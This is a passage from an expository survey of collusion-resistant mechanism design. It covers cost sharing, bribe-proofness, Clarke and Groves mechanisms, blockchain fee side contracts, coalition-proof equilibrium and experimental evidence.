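Juarez (2013), in *Group strategyproof cost sharing*, shows that the set of group strategyproof mechanisms depends on how ties are broken. If a mechanism always serves indifferent people, it is group strategyproof exactly when its shares are cross-monotonic. If it never serves them, the group strategyproof mechanisms form a different family, which offers the service to people in sequence. These mechanisms suit services that become more expensive as more people use them. Suppose A's price is 6, and B's price is 8 if A accepts and 6 if she refuses. If A's value is exactly 6, the mechanism should leave her out, since she could otherwise refuse at no loss to herself and lower B's price.

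In *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* (2010), Pountourakis and Vidali drop the assumption that one tie-breaking rule applies everywhere. They characterize the cost shares that can belong to a strongly group strategyproof mechanism, whatever the costs are, with a condition that they call Fence Monotonicity. It considers all the groups that include a given set $L$ and lie within a larger set $U$, and has three parts:

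- At least one of these groups lets all its members pay their lowest price at the same time. The lowest price is the least that a person pays in any of these groups.
- Each person in $U$ but outside $L$ belongs to one of these groups in which everyone outside $L$ pays their lowest price.
- If someone would pay even less in a group that leaves out part of $L$, then some of the people left out could join that group and pay no more than their own lowest price.

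One of their examples shows why the first part is necessary. Persons 1 and 2 want the service at any price, while persons 3 and 4 value it at exactly 30. Everyone who gets the service pays 30, with two exceptions. Person 1 pays 20 if the mechanism serves persons 1, 2 and 3, and person 2 pays 20 if it serves persons 1, 2 and 4. Persons 1 and 2 can never both pay 20, so at least one pays 30. If person 1 pays 30, person 3 can insist on the service while person 4 withdraws. This lowers person 1's price to 20 and leaves persons 3 and 4 no better or worse off. If person 2 pays 30, person 4 can insist while person 3 withdraws, so no tie-breaking rule prevents both manipulations.

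Cross-monotonic shares always satisfy Fence Monotonicity, but other shares can too, and they sometimes recover more of the cost. *On Budget-Balanced Group-Strategyproof Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Immorlica and Pountourakis, 2012) uses the characterization to study edge cover, in which each unit of cost serves a pair of compatible people. Cross-monotonic shares can recover only half of this cost, but a more complicated group strategyproof mechanism recovers all of it. However, Pountourakis and Vidali prove that, for some families of cost functions, no group strategyproof mechanism can guarantee revenue within any fixed factor of the cost. They also do not know whether a fast algorithm exists for running the mechanisms they describe.

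## Coalitions whose members can pay each other

The neighbour who valued a water connection at 3 would have reported 4 if the other two had covered her loss. Neither definition of group strategyproofness covers such a deal. When members can pay each other, a coalition can gain from any joint misreport that raises its members' total payoff, since the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Two people can also jointly manipulate the best-known mechanism that uses payments to make individuals honest, even if they never pay each other.

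### The Clarke mechanism

Suppose a group must decide on a project that serves everybody or nobody, such as closing a street to cars. Let $v_i$ be what the project is worth to person $i$ after her share of the cost, which can be negative. Everyone reports a value $w_i$, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more. Without payments, people would exaggerate. In 1971 Edward Clarke proposed that each person pay for the harm that her report does to the others. If the decision would be the same without her report, she pays nothing. If her report changes the decision, she is *pivotal* and pays

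$$\Big|\sum_{j \neq i} w_j\Big|,$$

the amount by which the others together preferred the opposite decision. The money leaves the group. What she pays to change the decision does not depend on her own report, so by being honest she pays it only when the change is worth at least that much to her. The marginal cost mechanism for water networks uses the same principle.

Now suppose A and B each value a project at 1 and C values it at −10.

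| Reports of A, B and C | Sum | Project | Who pays | Final gains of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −10 | −8 | rejected | C pays 2 | 0, 0, −2 |
| 11, 1, −10 | 2 | accepted | A pays 9 | −8, 1, −10 |
| 11, 11, −10 | 12 | accepted | nobody | 1, 1, −10 |

If A exaggerates alone, she pays 9 for a project worth 1 to her. If B exaggerates too, each of their reports outweighs C's on its own, so removing either one wouldn't change the outcome, and neither of them pays. Both are strictly better off, so the mechanism fails even weak group strategyproofness.

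A and B take a risk if they are unsure of C's value. If it is −15, the project still goes ahead, but each of them is now pivotal and pays 4. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, describe this trade-off, in which a larger exaggeration makes the pair surer of the decision but exposes them to larger payments. They also note that a designer who knows who belongs to each coalition can treat it as one person. A and B would then jointly report 22 and pay 10.

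### Why other payments do not help

A designer might try to repair the mechanism by changing the payments. In 1973, Theodore Groves described a family of mechanisms that includes Clarke's. If the project goes ahead, person $i$ receives the sum of the others' reports plus an amount $h_i$. If it does not, she receives only $h_i$. The designer may choose any $h_i$ that depends only on the others' reports, and a negative total means that she pays. Green and Laffont showed that this family contains every mechanism that makes honesty a best report for each individual and always chooses the decision with the greater total value.

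No choice of $h_i$ protects against pairs who share their money. Take two people, $i$ and $j$, and let everyone else report 0. The pair's total receipts cannot vary while the decision stays the same, because the pair would always pick the reports that bring in most. The total must also be the same for both decisions, because otherwise a pair whose combined value is close to zero would misreport to get the better-paid decision. Call this total $K$. Adding up the two people's receipts then gives

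$$h_i(w_j) + h_j(w_i) = \begin{cases} K - w_i - w_j & \text{if } w_i + w_j \ge 0, \\ K & \text{if } w_i + w_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

By the upper line, $h_i$ must fall by 1 whenever $w_j$ rises by 1. This holds at every level of $w_j$, because for any $w_j$ there is a $w_i$ large enough for the project to go ahead. Likewise, $h_j$ must fall by 1 whenever $w_i$ rises by 1. The sum must then equal $K - w_i - w_j$ in all cases, which contradicts the lower line.

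Elaine Bennett and David Conn independently proved the result for pairs. Green and Laffont add that, for any size from two up to one less than the whole population, no mechanism in the family resists coalitions of exactly that size.

They are more optimistic about large populations. Suppose the members of a coalition don't know what the $N$ people outside it will report, and expect the sum of those reports to be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $N$. The best plan for $n$ members is for each to report about $n$ times their average value. If each of them values the project at 1, and $n$ is small compared with $N$, each can expect to gain roughly

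$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{2\sqrt{2\pi N}}.$$

This is about 0.002 for a pair among 10,000 people and 0.016 for ten among a million. Green and Laffont prove that, as the population grows, it becomes very unlikely that any coalition smaller than about the sixth root of the population (10 people in a million) can gain more than a fixed amount per member. They expect larger coalitions to have trouble enforcing their agreements and keeping them secret. But the result depends on the colluders not knowing the values of people outside the coalition. A and B know C's value, so they gain for certain.

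### Bribes

Green and Laffont consider only mechanisms that always choose the decision with the greater total value. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, drops this requirement and finds that little changes. He calls a rule **bribe-proof** if no person $j$ can pay another person $i$ to misreport so that both gain. Since the bribe just moves money between them, such a bribe exists exactly when $i$'s misreport raises the sum of their gains. The definition also rules out profitable misreports by one person acting alone, so a bribe-proof rule is strategyproof.

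The median rule on a single scale passes this test in one narrow case, when everyone loses 1 for each unit of distance between the result and their peak. To move the median towards himself, $j$ must bribe someone on the other side. That person loses the full distance of the move and $j$ gains at most the same amount, so no bribe is worth paying.

Three people can still make a deal, as when the people at 8 and 9 paid the person at 5 to report 8. She loses 3 and they gain 3 each, so all three are better off if the other two each pay her 2.

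Even the protection against bribes within pairs disappears when the assumptions change slightly. If the outcome must be a whole number, a median voter with a peak at 5.4 loses only 0.2 when the outcome moves from 5 to 6, and a person at 8 gains 1, so a payment between those amounts benefits both. If some people care more than others about each unit of distance, a median voter who cares little will accept a small bribe from someone who cares a lot.

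Schummer proves the following for settings with finitely many outcomes where each person's possible valuations form a connected set, meaning that any valuation can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. Under a bribe-proof rule, one person's report can never affect another person's final payoff. To see why, let $i$'s valuation change gradually until the result switches. At that point $i$ is indifferent between the old result and the new one, so a tiny bribe is enough to change $i$'s report. If another person $j$ is not also indifferent, $j$ gains by paying the bribe, so the rule is not bribe-proof.

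A rule can meet this condition and still depend on what people report. In Schummer's example, two people have neighbouring offices, and one has an air conditioner whose noise is as bad for the other as losing exactly 1 unit of money. The rule lets the owner run it if he pays her 1, so she is equally well off either way. This works only because the designer knows exactly how much money would compensate her for the noise.

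If the possible valuations are varied enough, only constant rules, which ignore all reports, are bribe-proof. Specifically, for every possible valuation and every outcome, the person must have another possible valuation that gives that outcome a larger advantage over each of the others. The theorem holds for finitely many outcomes, and for infinitely many if valuations can change smoothly from one to another. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reaches the same conclusion under a weaker form of the condition on valuations, without assuming finiteness or smoothness.

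Schummer assumes that the two people know each other's valuations and trust each other to keep the bargain. His results hold even if most of the bribe is lost on its way from $j$ to $i$.

### Posted prices

Slightly more is possible when a seller or provider can serve some people and not others. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) studies settings where each person is either served or not and has a private value for being served. People who are not served pay nothing, and nobody pays more than they bid. A mechanism is **$t$-truthful** if no coalition of up to $t$ people can raise the sum of its members' gains by misreporting, whatever the others bid.

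Goldberg and Hartline prove that a mechanism is 2-truthful if and only if it is a posted-price mechanism, which offers each person a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on anybody's bid. Posted prices also resist larger coalitions, since no member's answer affects what any other member pays or gets, so any mechanism that resists pairs also resists groups of every size.

The proof that nothing else works compares what $j$ gains with what $i$ loses. Let $x_i(b)$ be the probability that the mechanism serves $i$ if she bids $b$ and the other bids stay fixed. Suppose that $j$ gains $g$ when $i$ bids $b$ instead of a lower amount $v$. If $v$ is her true value, the pair will exploit this unless her own loss is at least $g$. Her loss is at most

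$$(b - v)\,\big[x_i(b) - x_i(v)\big],$$

the extra chance that she gets served multiplied by the most she could overpay. Now divide the interval from $v$ to $b$ into $k$ equal steps. The same limit applies to each step, because $i$'s true value might lie at the start of that step. Adding up the limits gives

$$g \ \le \ \frac{1}{k}\,(b-v)\,\big[x_i(b) - x_i(v)\big]$$

for every $k$, so $g$ cannot be positive. Running the argument in the other direction shows that $g$ cannot be negative either. So $i$'s bid never affects $j$, and $j$ must face a price fixed in advance.

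Moulin mechanisms fail this test because each neighbour's share depends on who else accepts. For a project that serves everybody or nobody, the theorem allows only a constant decision. Whether A is served may depend only on A's report, and whether B is served only on B's. Since A and B are always served together, the decision cannot depend on either report.

A seller who posts prices can lose much of her potential revenue if she doesn't know what buyers will pay. Suppose she can make unlimited copies of a film for free and knows only that every value lies between 1 and $h$. Goldberg and Hartline show that no posted-price mechanism, randomized or not, can guarantee more than a fraction $1/\ln h$ of the revenue from the best single price. For $h = 100$ this is about 22%.

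A mechanism can avoid this limit by allowing a small chance that collusion succeeds. It computes a summary of the bids, such as the number of people willing to pay a certain price, and randomly perturbs it before using it to set prices. Suppose it rounds the number of buyers down to the nearest of a set of randomly placed marks 100 apart. Five colluders can change the count by at most 5, so they can change the rounded number only if a mark falls within the range of counts they can produce, which happens at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, they in effect face a posted price.

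### Colluders who do not know each other's preferences

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two people value a painting at 10 and 8. If both bid their true values, the first wins and pays 8. She could instead pay her rival 3 to bid 0, and then pay the seller nothing. But if she doesn't know his value, someone who doesn't want the painting could claim to value it at 8 and collect 3 for a bid of 0 that he would have made anyway.

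Jacques Crémer studied this difficulty in 1996. According to Schummer, Crémer let people who face a Groves mechanism for a yes-or-no decision set up a smaller mechanism among themselves. They report their values to the smaller mechanism, which determines what they report to the main one and what they pay each other. The smaller mechanism must also be strategyproof, or its members will cheat one another. Crémer found that no pair can manipulate some Groves mechanisms in this way. Groups of three can manipulate all of them, but two members of any such group can in turn manipulate the group's smaller mechanism.

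Esö and Schummer (2004), in *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions*, study a bidder who offers a rival money to stay out of the auction. Such a contract is easy to enforce because people can often check who took part. Esö and Schummer interpret their results as showing that no efficient and strategyproof auction is immune to very simple bribes, even when bidders don't know each other's values.

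Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort asked whether a designer could exploit the difficulties colluders face. According to Che and Kim's *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006), Laffont and Martimort found in 1997 that, in a model with two agents, the designer loses nothing to collusion if the agents' private information is independent. In 2000 they found that she does lose if it is correlated.

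Che and Kim extend the positive results with a method they compare to selling the firm to the people in it. In their example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the cheaper supplier gets the job and receives the other's bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one bids 1 and the buyer always pays 1.

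Suppose the buyer instead always pays 2/3 to the *higher* bidder, who must pay the lower bidder the lower bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost $\theta$ bids $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\theta$. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier does the job for 0.6 and earns 0.3, and the other keeps the remaining 0.07. Their joint profit is 2/3 minus the lower cost, which is the most they could make from a payment of 2/3, so they gain nothing by colluding. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) explains why the fixed total matters. A cartel coordinates its reports to get any given allocation on the best terms available, but here the buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers report.

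Che and Kim prove that if everyone is risk neutral and private information is independent, the designer can get any expected payoff she could get without collusion. She charges the group a fixed amount equal to that payoff and lets it keep the rest. The group may prefer a different plan from hers, but to carry one out it must get its members to reveal their private information, and the fixed charge leaves too little profit to make honesty worthwhile for them.

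With more than two agents, the method also works for many kinds of correlated information. If only some of the agents collude, the designer must know who two of the colluders are, and honesty must be best for the other agents whatever everyone's information turns out to be. Otherwise the coalition could profit at the other agents' expense.

The guarantee covers the designer's payoff, and it assumes that the coalition forms only after everybody has signed up. If the suppliers' costs are 0.8 and 0.9, they are paid 2/3 in total for a job that costs them at least 0.8. Each signed up because they knew only their own cost and did not expect to lose money. If they had compared costs first, they would have refused. Che and Kim acknowledge that their method fails if agents can collude on whether to take part.

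### Side contracts on blockchains

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each new block has room for only a limited number of transactions, and users bid fees to get theirs in. A transaction fee mechanism determines which transactions the block confirms, what the users pay, and how much of that goes to the operator who adds the block, called a miner on systems such as Bitcoin.

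Collusion is a practical concern in blockchain fee auctions. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, point out that users can easily find the large miners, who are well known, and that smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, can enforce side payments. The miner also helps to run the auction. Suppose a block has room for three bids, confirms the top two, and charges both the third bid. With bids of 10, 8 and 3, the miner earns 6. If the miner gets the third user to bid just under 8, the revenue rises to almost 16. The third user still pays nothing, because the transaction remains unconfirmed, and the two can split the gain of almost 10.

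Chung and Shi consider three requirements:

- User incentive compatibility: honest bidding is a best strategy for each user if the miner follows the rules.
- Miner incentive compatibility: following the rules is a best strategy for the miner.
- $c$-side-contract-proofness: the miner and up to $c$ users can never raise the sum of their gains by deviating.

Their main theorem is that when block size is finite, no non-trivial mechanism, deterministic or randomized, meets even the user condition and 1-side-contract-proofness together. The trivial mechanism confirms no transactions and pays the miner nothing.

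Under Ethereum's EIP-1559 mechanism, each user pays a base fee set in advance, which the system destroys. A close variant meets all three requirements if the block has room for every user who accepts the fee, but not when space is scarce. Suppose two users want the last place and both value it above the fee. If the mechanism picks one at random, the miner can sell the place to the other. If it lets them outbid each other, they have a reason to bid less than the place is worth to them. Goldberg and Hartline's posted prices avoid this conflict because the price offered to each person doesn't depend on anyone else's bid.

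Chung and Shi suggest avoiding the theorem by counting a cost that their basic model ignores. A posted transaction may stay pending and go into a later block, so the user who bid almost 8 for a transaction worth 3 could overpay by up to 5. If cheating carries any fixed fraction of this worst-case cost, their *burning second-price auction* meets all three requirements for coalitions of any chosen size. The auction chooses partly at random which eligible bids to confirm, and it confirms fewer transactions as the assumed cost of cheating approaches zero.

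Another response is to weaken the collusion requirement. Tim Roughgarden proposed requiring only that the miner and users cannot take money from the protocol through an off-chain agreement. The inflated third bid takes money only from other users, so it breaks side-contract-proofness but not Roughgarden's condition. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, prove that his condition is strictly weaker than side-contract-proofness, but that the only deterministic mechanism that combines it with the user and miner conditions is still the trivial one. Randomized mechanisms achieve at most 84.2% of the maximum total value in the worst case. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, also prove an impossibility result and suggest several ways to relax the model that avoid it.

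More recent work considers the colluders' own incentives. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) distinguishes several degrees of collusion-proofness. The strongest assumes that the miner and a user maximise their joint gain, while the weakest assumes that users respond to a contract the miner proposes, with each acting in their own interest. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, require that the collusion itself be incentive-compatible and leave no participant worse off. They find that, for a single bidder, the mechanisms that resist such collusion and give the bidder no reason to misreport are exactly the posted prices that are not too high.

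Suppose, for example, that the fee goes to the miner and the user's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. At a posted price of 4, a miner who knows that the user's value is 3 would secretly return 2 of the fee, and both would gain. A miner who does not know the value would have to offer the rebate to every user, which lowers the expected revenue from 2.4 to 1.6, so the miner will not offer it. At a posted price of 8, a rebate of 3 raises the expected revenue from 1.6 to 2.5, so the miner gains by offering it even without knowing the user's value.

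## Coalition-proof equilibrium and agreements that members would keep

A program on a blockchain can enforce a side payment between a miner and a user, but two voters who agree to trade votes usually have no way to enforce their agreement. Each fills in her own ballot and decides at that point whether to keep her promise. Under the definitions of group strategyproofness, such an agreement counts as a threat whether or not its members would keep it.

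### Strong Nash equilibrium

A rule becomes a game once people choose what to report. A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing her own report while the others keep theirs. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter concept, **strong Nash equilibrium**, in which no group can gain either. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the reports and $u_i(x)$ the value to person $i$ of the result. Then $x$ is a strong Nash equilibrium if there is no coalition $S$ and no joint change $y_S$ such that

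$$u_i(y_S, x_{-S}) > u_i(x) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

A rule is weakly group strategyproof exactly when honest reports form a strong Nash equilibrium at every profile.

Many games have no strong equilibrium. One reason is that the whole population counts as a coalition, so an outcome cannot be a strong equilibrium if another attainable outcome is better for everybody. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two people does best by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not a strong one because both people would be better off cooperating.

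Majority cycles can also give some coalition a reason to change any result. Suppose one person ranks three options a, b, c from best to worst, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Any two of them can force any result by voting together. If the result is a, the second and third people prefer c. If it is c, the first and second prefer b. If it is b, the first and third prefer a.

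### Self-enforcing agreements

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider people who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement that they all want to keep must be a Nash equilibrium, but this is not enough, because a group may still find a plausible change that benefits all its members. Aumann's concept is too strict, since it lets a group's plan to deviate rule out an agreement even if the group would not keep to that plan.

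The **coalition-proof Nash equilibrium** applies the same test to the agreement and to every plan to break it. The definition builds up from small groups to large ones:

1. For one person, an agreement is coalition-proof if she cannot do better by changing her report.
2. For $n$ people, an agreement is *self-enforcing* if every smaller group's part of it is coalition-proof for that group, given that everybody outside the group keeps to the agreement.
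3. A self-enforcing agreement among $n$ people is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement is better for all of them.

With two people, the self-enforcing agreements are the Nash equilibria, and a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both. With three people, one checks whether any single person, then any pair, then all three could gain from a self-enforcing deviation.

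The definition makes strong assumptions about who talks to whom. Members of a group that breaks an agreement may secretly plan to cheat one another, but they cannot bring in outsiders, and the outsiders do not react.

### The vote trade between A and B

In the two-issue example, A and B could each raise their value from −2 to 2 if they both voted yes on the two motions. The table gives their values, A's first, when C votes no on both motions.

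| | B votes honestly | B votes yes on both |
|---|---|---|
| **A votes honestly** | −2, −2 | 4, −4 |
| **A votes yes on both** | −4, 4 | 2, 2 |

The pact puts A and B in a prisoners' dilemma. A does better by voting honestly whatever B does, getting 4 rather than 2 if B keeps the pact and −2 rather than −4 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so the pact is not self-enforcing.

Honest voting, by contrast, is coalition-proof here. No individual can gain by lying. The only result that A and B both prefer is the one in which both motions pass, and they can reach it only through the pact. C already has her best result, so no group that includes her can make all its members better off.

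### Why strategyproof rules usually pass

In 1998 Bezalel Peleg proved that almost all equilibria in dominant strategies are coalition-proof. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do, as honesty is under a strategyproof rule. The result is easiest to understand when nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes.

Suppose a coalition misreports under a strategyproof rule and changes the outcome from $z$ to $y$, which all its members prefer. If every member reported honestly, the outcome would be $z$ again. Let $Q$ be a smallest group of members who can change the outcome from $y$ by switching to honest reports together. When all but one of them have switched, the outcome is still $y$, and it changes when the last one switches. Her honest report cannot give her a worse outcome than her lie, and she is not indifferent, so she prefers the new outcome to $y$. Any member of $Q$ could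 have been the last, so all of them prefer it.

$Q$ cannot be the whole coalition, because the whole coalition would get $z$, which its members like less than $y$. So a smaller group always gains by abandoning the pact. Its members will also stay honest, because they too are a group under a strategyproof rule and the same argument applies to them. Every such pact therefore fails. In a pact between two people, $Q$ is a single person who gains by breaking it.

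Peleg and Sudhölter's theorem on generalized medians over several scales concerns this kind of setting, with finitely many levels and strict rankings. Their proof also uses a smallest group that regrets its misreports, but its members return to honest reports one scale at a time.

The argument fails if a member can be indifferent, as often happens when money is involved. In the Clarke example, A and B both report 11, so they get the project without paying. If A returns to her true value of 1, B's report still outweighs C's −10, so the project goes ahead and A still pays nothing. Neither A nor B gains by breaking the pact, so it is self-enforcing, and it gives each of them 1 instead of 0. Peleg also showed in 1998 that pivotal mechanisms such as Clarke's are not coalition-proof.

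A and B may still hesitate, since a lone overbidder ends up at −8. An honest report is just as good for each of them if the other keeps the pact, and better if the other breaks it. Honesty is always a best report under a strategyproof rule, so a member never does better by keeping a pact to lie than by reporting honestly, and at best she does equally well. The equilibrium concept assumes that the members trust one another to keep the pact.

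Here is how some other pacts from the earlier examples fare.

| Rule | Pact | What happens if one member breaks it | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The people at 8 and 9 both report 10 | If the person at 8 reports 8, the result falls from 6.0 to 5.6, which she likes less | yes |
| Plurality | 25 supporters of C vote for B to defeat A | B still wins, and C has no chance | yes |
| Median on each of two scales | A and B both report (5, 5) | An honest A ends up 5 from her peak instead of 7.1 | no |
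| Random dictatorship | Two people both name their second choice | The one who names her favourite expects 0.95 instead of 0.9 | no |
| Second-price auction | The bidder with value 8 accepts 3 in advance to bid 0 | If he bids 8 after all, he still loses to the bid of 10 | yes |
| Median with a bribe | The person at 5 accepts 4 in advance to report 8 | She keeps the money and also gets her favourite level | no |

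The mean and plurality are not strategyproof, so coalition members may have good reasons to keep lying under these rules. In the second-price auction, as in the Clarke mechanism, a bribed bidder has nothing to gain from honesty.

Shigehiro Serizawa applied the same idea to pairs in 2006. He looked for rules that no individual can manipulate and no pair can manipulate through a pact that neither member would want to betray. By the argument above, every strategyproof rule meets this condition if nobody is ever indifferent. The condition excludes more rules when people trade or share private goods, because a person may then be indifferent between outcomes that give her the same bundle.

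### Pacts with votes to spare

The unravelling argument relies on groups of cheaters as well as individuals, which matters in larger assemblies. In the assembly of 101, a trade between 11 voters of type A and 11 of type B passes both motions by one vote, so any one of the 22 can then gain by voting honestly.

Suppose instead that 12 of each type join. Both motions now pass by 52 to 49, so a single defector changes neither result, and the pact is a Nash equilibrium. But two type A voters who defect together defeat the second motion and each raise their payoff from 2 to 4. Neither would want to undo this, so the pact is still not coalition-proof.

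A, B and C each care most about a different one of three issues. If they all vote yes on everything, each gets 1 instead of −1, and no single voter can change any result. But A and B can agree to vote no on C's issue, which gives them 3 each and leaves C with −5.

Peleg and Sudhölter use an example of this kind to distinguish two standards. In the example, honest voting is coalition-proof but not strongly coalition-proof. Strong coalition-proofness requires that no coalition can gain from any plan that is a Nash equilibrium among its members, even if some subgroup would break that plan.

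Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *Immunity to credible deviations from the truth*, call a rule immune to credible manipulations if no group can gain from an agreement that its members would find credible. This condition lies between individual and group strategyproofness, and in their setting it is equivalent to honesty being strongly coalition-proof. They identify which strategyproof rules meet it for a large family of decisions about public goods. Issue-by-issue majority does not meet it, as the pact with 12 voters of each type shows.

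The stronger standard seems more realistic for large groups. With 20 voters of each type in the pact, each motion has 60 votes, and ten type A voters would have to defect together to defeat the second. They would need to find one another, agree in secret and trust each other, even though they were all cheating their partners. A pact with votes to spare may well survive, although it isn't coalition-proof.

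### Games without a coalition-proof equilibrium

Under a strategyproof rule without indifference, honest reporting is always a coalition-proof equilibrium, but other games may have none. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, give the example of a game in which three players each pick heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two.

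In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 pick heads and player 3 picks tails. Players 1 and 2 can then both switch to tails and win. If instead all three choose at random, players 1 and 2 both match player 3 only a quarter of the time, and they can do better by agreeing to pick the same side. In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 can gain by changing their choices together in one of these ways.

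Moreno and Wooders solve the problem by letting players coordinate their random choices. Players 1 and 2 both follow a single coin toss, while player 3 picks at random. Each side then wins half the time, and no group can improve on this. With joint lotteries, the game has exactly one coalition-proof equilibrium.

Even with joint lotteries, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. In another three-player game, which Moreno and Wooders take from Ezra Einy and Peleg, whoever is worst off under an agreement can always find a partner to leave it with, and neither would then want to break the new arrangement. Suppose, however, that players repeatedly rule out options that are always worse than some alternative. If one of the remaining agreements is at least as good for everyone as all the others, a coalition-proof equilibrium exists.

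### Designing for strong equilibrium

A designer may care more about the outcome than about whether people report their preferences truthfully. She may want a mechanism that has at least one strong equilibrium at every preference profile, and whose strong equilibria all lead to outcomes she considers right. Economists call this strong implementation.

Eric Maskin showed in 1979 that a mechanism can implement a social choice rule in strong equilibrium only if the rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity. This means that an outcome the rule selects at one profile must also be selected at any other profile where it has not fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. To see why, suppose a set of messages is a strong equilibrium at the first profile and produces the selected outcome. If a coalition could gain by changing its messages at the second profile, its members would all prefer some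 outcome they could reach together to the current one. They would also have preferred it at the first profile, because the current outcome has not fallen in their rankings, so the messages would not have been a strong equilibrium there. The messages are therefore still a strong equilibrium at the second profile, and the rule must select their outcome.

Monotonicity is not sufficient for implementation in strong equilibrium. Suppose three people choose among three options and may rank them in any order, and the designer considers an option right if two people rank it first. When persons 1 and 2 rank c first and person 3 ranks it last, a strong equilibrium must yield c. If person 3 had a message that changed the result, she would send it, so the messages of persons 1 and 2 secure c whatever she does. By the same reasoning, any two people can secure any option. When preferences form a cycle,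 two people prefer another option to whichever one is chosen, and they can secure it. A mechanism that always selects an option two people rank first therefore has no strong equilibrium for some rankings.

Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen gave a necessary and sufficient condition in 1991. Roughly, the designer must be able to specify, for every right outcome and every coalition, which outcomes the coalition could reach by breaking away. None of these outcomes may be better than the right one for every member of the coalition, and no wrong outcome may pass the same test.

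Single-peaked preferences remove the cycles. Suppose five people with peaks at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 use the median rule. If all five report 0, the result is 0 and nobody can change it alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with a result that nobody wants. It is not a strong equilibrium, because the people with peaks at 5, 8 and 9 can all report 5 and move the result to 5, which they all prefer. In general, a majority prefers the median peak to any other result and can get it if they all report it. Every strong equilibrium of the median rule therefore gives the median peak.

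*On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness* extends this to any voting mechanism on a single scale. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a strong equilibrium to exist, and shows that any strong equilibrium leads to the outcome of some generalized median. A designer who wants strong equilibria is therefore limited to the outcomes of medians with phantoms, however elaborate the mechanism. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, apply the weaker concept of coalition-proof equilibrium to the same design problem and to competition between firms.

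### Evidence from the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) tested whether people form such agreements. They used the matching game, with circles and squares in place of heads and tails. Each group had a Blue, a Red and a White player. If all three chose the same figure, Blue and Red each earned \$7.50 and White earned nothing. Otherwise White earned \$15 and the other two earned nothing.

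Before choosing, the players could exchange typed messages for 15 minutes. Each could write to either of the others privately or to both at once. They did not know who was in their group, and they played only once.

In 59 of 69 plays, Blue and Red chose the same figure. They won 31 times, or 45%, which is not significantly different from the 50% that the coalition-proof equilibrium predicts. If all three players had chosen independently at random, Blue and Red would have won about 25% of the time. The data clearly reject this hypothesis, and they also reject any mixture of the game's Nash equilibria.

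The ten failures to match do not fit the theory unless people make mistakes. Moreno and Wooders read the transcripts and traced four of the failures to a last-minute proposal to change the figure. In three others, a player chose a different figure from the one agreed. Their statistical model assumes that each player chooses at random some fraction of the time, which they estimate at 16%. With these errors included, the coalition-proof equilibrium fits the data well. In later sessions, people played three times with new partners, and the estimate fell from 14.5% in first plays to 2.5% in later plays.

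The experiment shows that pairs with a common interest find each other and coordinate, as the theory of coalitions assumes. It does not test whether people break agreements when tempted to, because Blue and Red, unlike A and B in the vote trade, never had anything to gain from cheating each other.

*An experiment on credibility and communication structure* (Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which three players can coordinate on a better or a worse equilibrium, but two of them can gain by leaving the better one together. When all messages were public, the players reached the better equilibrium. When pairs could message each other privately, the players should, in theory, have ignored the messages and settled for the worse equilibrium, and the data matched this prediction. The possibility of a secret side agreement was enough to undermine a good agreement among all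 three.

### Obvious manipulations

Besides whether members would keep a pact, which is the concern of coalition-proofness, researchers have recently studied whether people would notice an opportunity to manipulate. In 2020 Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill called a misreport by one person an obvious manipulation if it improves either the best or the worst outcome she could get across all the reports the others might make. People who do not fully understand a rule can see that such a lie is profitable.

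Doi and colleagues extend the idea to groups. They call a joint misreport an obvious group manipulation if it improves the group's best case or its worst case, meaning that some member gains and none loses. A group may have several worst cases because its members can disagree about which is worst, and the misreport only needs to guarantee an improvement on one of them.

In markets where people exchange houses, the individual version excludes almost nothing. Under mild assumptions, a rule satisfies it whenever nobody ends up with a house worse than her own and no two people would want to swap afterwards. The group version leaves only top trading cycles when all strict rankings are allowed. In general, the group version neither implies strategyproofness nor follows from it.

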